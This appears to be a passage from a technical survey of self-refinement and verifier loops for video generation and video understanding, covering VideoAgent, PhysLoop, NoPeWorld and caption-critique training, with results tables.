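At t = 0.2, the mixture is one fifth prediction and four fifths noise, so the generator has to fill in most of the video again. Each repetition tends to move the video towards ones to which the generator assigns higher probability. This is a form of sharpening, because nothing in the loop checks whether the more probable version is right. When Jang and colleagues repeated the loop eight times on an image generator, the pictures became less varied and mostly showed a few kinds of object. Videos mostly kept their content and lost jitter and flicker, which they attribute to the strong connection between neighbouring frames.

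Repeating the loop too often oversaturates colours, especially in still backgrounds. The program therefore compares successive predictions and refines only the regions where they differ by more than a set amount, which are mostly the moving parts.

The next table shows how often a robot grasped an object successfully in about 155 generated videos, as judged by Gemini 3 Flash.

| Method | Cosmos-Predict2.5 | Wan2.2 | Time |
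|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 79.2% | 77.3% | 1× |
| Twice as many steps | 78.6% | 83.1% | 2× |
| Best of four, chosen by a separate verifier | 84.4% | 80.5% | about 4× |
| Self-refinement | 89.6% | 85.7% | about 1.5× |

Self-refinement did best with both generators, but with Wan2.2 it beat doubling the steps by only about four videos. The verifier was a 7-billion-parameter model, so the comparison does not show that self-refinement would beat a strong verifier.

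The evidence that refinement makes motion smoother is stronger than the evidence that it improves physics. People preferred the refined videos to ordinary ones in 84% of votes on physics, counting ties as half. On one physics benchmark, Gemini's pass rate rose from 29.3% to 40.0%, but on VideoPhy-2 prompts it rose only from 54.5% to 55.6%. When the researchers compared generated falls with real ones, the average error in the object's path shrank by just 3%.

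On visual puzzles, refinement raised the success rate from 10% to 80% for tracing a path through a graph but left it near zero for mazes. Jang and colleagues suggest that the generator lacks the knowledge to solve mazes, so an external verifier would probably be needed.

*Self-Refining VLA Sampling* (Duan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applied the same loop to a model that generates robot movements instead of video. When the robot carried out ten movements before looking again, refinement raised the number of successes in 400 attempts from 255 to 267. When it looked again after every movement, successes fell from 264 to 257. Averaging the original and refined movements and then refining the average gave 285 successes.

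Differences between successive predictions also helped distinguish failed attempts from successful ones, since they were larger in the failed attempt about 85% of the time. A robot could use large differences as a warning, but Duan and colleagues calculated them only over completed attempts.

### Collisions a generator can predict but does not avoid

Dai and colleagues studied video world models, which generate what a camera would show as a user steers it through a scene. When the user steered into an obstacle, five of the six models showed the camera passing through it or erased the obstacle on 77% to 95% of routes. The sixth usually showed the camera backing away. Describing the obstacle's position in the prompt hardly helped the other five.

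The models' internal states nevertheless contained information about the coming collision. The researchers ran 729 videos from the game engine Unreal Engine through each model and trained a small network to predict from its internal states which movements would hit something. The engine supplied the true positions of the obstacles. The resulting system, NoPeWorld, uses this network to score 34 possible movements and replaces an unsafe command with the safe movement closest to what the user wanted.

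Violations fell from 74% to 16% on average across the six models. In tests on one model, a network that read the pixels instead of the internal states helped little or not at all in choosing movements. The generator had therefore already computed something close to a judgment, but its output did not reflect it. This resembles a generation-verification gap inside the generator, although the judgment only became usable with a simulator's labels.

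### VideoAgent

VideoAgent was an early attempt to build a full training loop for video. It extends AVDC, in which a generator makes a video of a robot completing a task and a program converts the motion into commands for the robot.

1. The generator makes a video plan from a picture of the scene and an instruction.
2. The same generator refines the plan, taking its previous version as an additional input. It learned to do this from recorded demonstrations.
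3. GPT-4 Turbo accepts or rejects the refined plan, and a rejection leads to another refinement.
4. A simulated robot carries out the accepted plan.
5. If the robot succeeds, the attempt joins the training data, and the researchers fine-tune the generator for the next round.

On 11 tasks in the Meta-World simulator, the first four steps raised the average success rate from 19.6% to 22.3%. Soni and colleagues report that VideoAgent improved consistently across tasks, but the gain from refinement came entirely from one task, closing a tap, where success rose from 12.0% to 46.7%. The average success rate on the other ten tasks fell slightly, from 20.4% to 19.9%.

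Training on successful attempts helped more reliably. Over two rounds, success at opening a door rose from 40.0% to 48.0% and then 58.7%, and success at the basketball task from 13.3% to 24.0% and then 28.0%. When the system could also replan after the robot got stuck, it averaged 53.7%, compared with 43.1% for AVDC with the same option. The robot's success is an external check because it does not depend on how convincing the video looks.

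More detailed criticism also helped. Giving the refinement model GPT-4 Turbo's verdict during training raised the average from 22.3% to 23.8%, and giving it written suggestions raised the average to 26.6%.

The researchers checked GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts against human labels on 36 videos. Their figures imply that the model accepted 17 of the 19 good videos and 9 of the 17 bad ones. After they changed the prompt to treat accepting a bad video as the worse mistake, it accepted 11 good videos and only 1 bad one. Its accuracy rose only from 69% to 75%, but the ratio of its acceptance rate for good videos to its acceptance rate for bad ones rose from 1.7 to almost 10. Accepting one more bad video would halve that ratio, so the exact figure means little.

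### PhysLoop

PhysLoop, from November 2026, uses a simulator to compute how objects move and a video generator to make the result look real. In the main version, GPT-6 Astra directs the work and Seedance 2.5 generates the video.

1. The language model turns a request into a specification with conditions for success.
2. It finds or creates the objects and writes a program that builds the scene.
3. A simulator, usually Unreal Engine, calculates the motion and renders it.
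4. The language model and a set of automatic tests check the simulated event.
5. Seedance changes the appearance of the rendered video and should leave the motion alone.
6. The language model checks the final video against the same conditions.

If a check fails, the language model revises the stage that caused the problem. In one task, a ball turns a paddle wheel, which knocks a second ball into a basket. The automatic tests check that the first ball touches the wheel, that the wheel touches the second ball, and that the second ball moves at least 0.45 metres. These tests use the simulator's record of positions rather than a few sampled frames.

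Chen and colleagues had people judge the results of 100 generation tasks and 50 repairs of faulty videos. The table also shows people's ratings of physical plausibility, out of five, and ratings from VideoCon-Physics, an automatic judge that processes 32 frames.

| Set-up | Tasks completed | Votes approving repairs | Human physics rating | Automatic physics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 alone | 73% | 19% | 3.80 | 21.5 |
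| GPT-6 Astra and simulator, no video generator | 80% | 61% | 3.94 | 12.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulator and Seedance 2.5 | 85% | 86% | 4.06 | 15.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, simulator and Seedance 2.5 | 71% | 79% | 3.82 | 20.2 |
| Kimi K3, simulator and Seedance 2.5 | 69% | 69% | 3.63 | 19.9 |

With Seedance fixed, switching the language model changed the completion rate by up to 16 points. With two of the three language models, the system did slightly worse on generation than Seedance alone, so adding a simulator did not guarantee improvement. The full system also had a lower realism rating than Seedance alone (3.72 versus 4.29).

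The automatic judge preferred Seedance alone, the opposite of the human verdict. Chen and colleagues suggest that such measures may favour the visual style of video generators and miss errors that unfold over time. Using this judge as the reward in a training loop could push a generator away from the videos that people found more physically plausible.

The comparison leaves some doubt about the source of the gains. PhysLoop could revise its simulation up to ten times, while the researchers kept the first valid output from each standalone generator. They also did not test the simulator without the checks, so it is unclear how much verification contributed. But extra calls to the video generator cannot explain the whole gain, because PhysLoop without a video generator still did better than every standalone generator on both generation and repair.

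The verifier still accepted many flawed videos. Chen and colleagues used PhysLoop to build a collection of 100,000 accepted videos and asked three people to check samples from it. In 17% of their 7,500 judgements, the three people found that the video broke the specification or failed to preserve the simulated motion. The researchers did not measure how many good videos the verifier rejected.

PhysLoop has not yet improved a video generator, since the researchers' next step is to train one on the collection. *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field and found no system that had both improved its own development procedure and shown that this improved later rounds of training a generator.

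### Questions and captions about video

Models that answer questions about videos can express judgements in words, so they could in principle train on their own feedback. Video-STaR (Zohar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapted the STaR method to this task. It replaces STaR's answer key with the videos' existing labels, such as the name of an action, and uses them both to choose which answers to train on and to give the model hints when it fails. The labels are only a partial check, because an answer that correctly names a pole vault passes even if it invents details of the jump.

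Fan and colleagues later took a different approach with Video-RSI, which improves the software around a video-understanding model and leaves the model's weights fixed. There is much less evidence on training with purely self-generated rewards for video questions than for questions about still images.

Captions provide a clearer test of whether feedback depends on the video. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), a model drafted captions, trained experts criticised them, and a model revised each caption using the critique. Cen, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on the results, then repeated the training with critiques from other sources. In one version, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the critiques from the captions alone.

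The caption score measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with a reference. The other column shows how often the trained model preferred a corrected caption to the faulty draft; guessing would score 50%.

| Source of the critiques | Caption score | Corrected caption preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, caption only | 10.9 | 44.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, caption and video | 12.7 | 62.0% |
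| People, before a second quality check | 14.8 | 73.1% |
| People, after a second quality check | 18.2 | 89.8% |

A model trained on critiques that Gemini wrote without seeing the video judged captions worse than chance. Training on corrected captions alone gave a caption score of 12.0, so the critiques written without the video seem to have done harm. Gemini's critiques were more useful when it watched the video, but still far less useful than the experts' critiques. The preference results are better evidence than the caption score, which may partly reward similar wording.

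Judges of generated videos can take a similar shortcut. Fan and colleagues cite tests in which the record of how a system made a video biased the verdicts of Qwen models. For example, a judge might approve a video with no car in it because the record states that the system added a red car.

Critiques also had to be complete and explain how to fix each error. Cen and colleagues tested this by altering the experts' critiques. The preference result fell from 89.8% to 47.1% when they added false statements, to 56.6% when they left out corrections, and to 67.2% when they pointed out errors without saying how to fix them.

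Before this training, Qwen3-VL-8B preferred the corrected caption 38.4% of the time. If it had chosen its own training captions from these pairs, it would have picked the faulty one more often.
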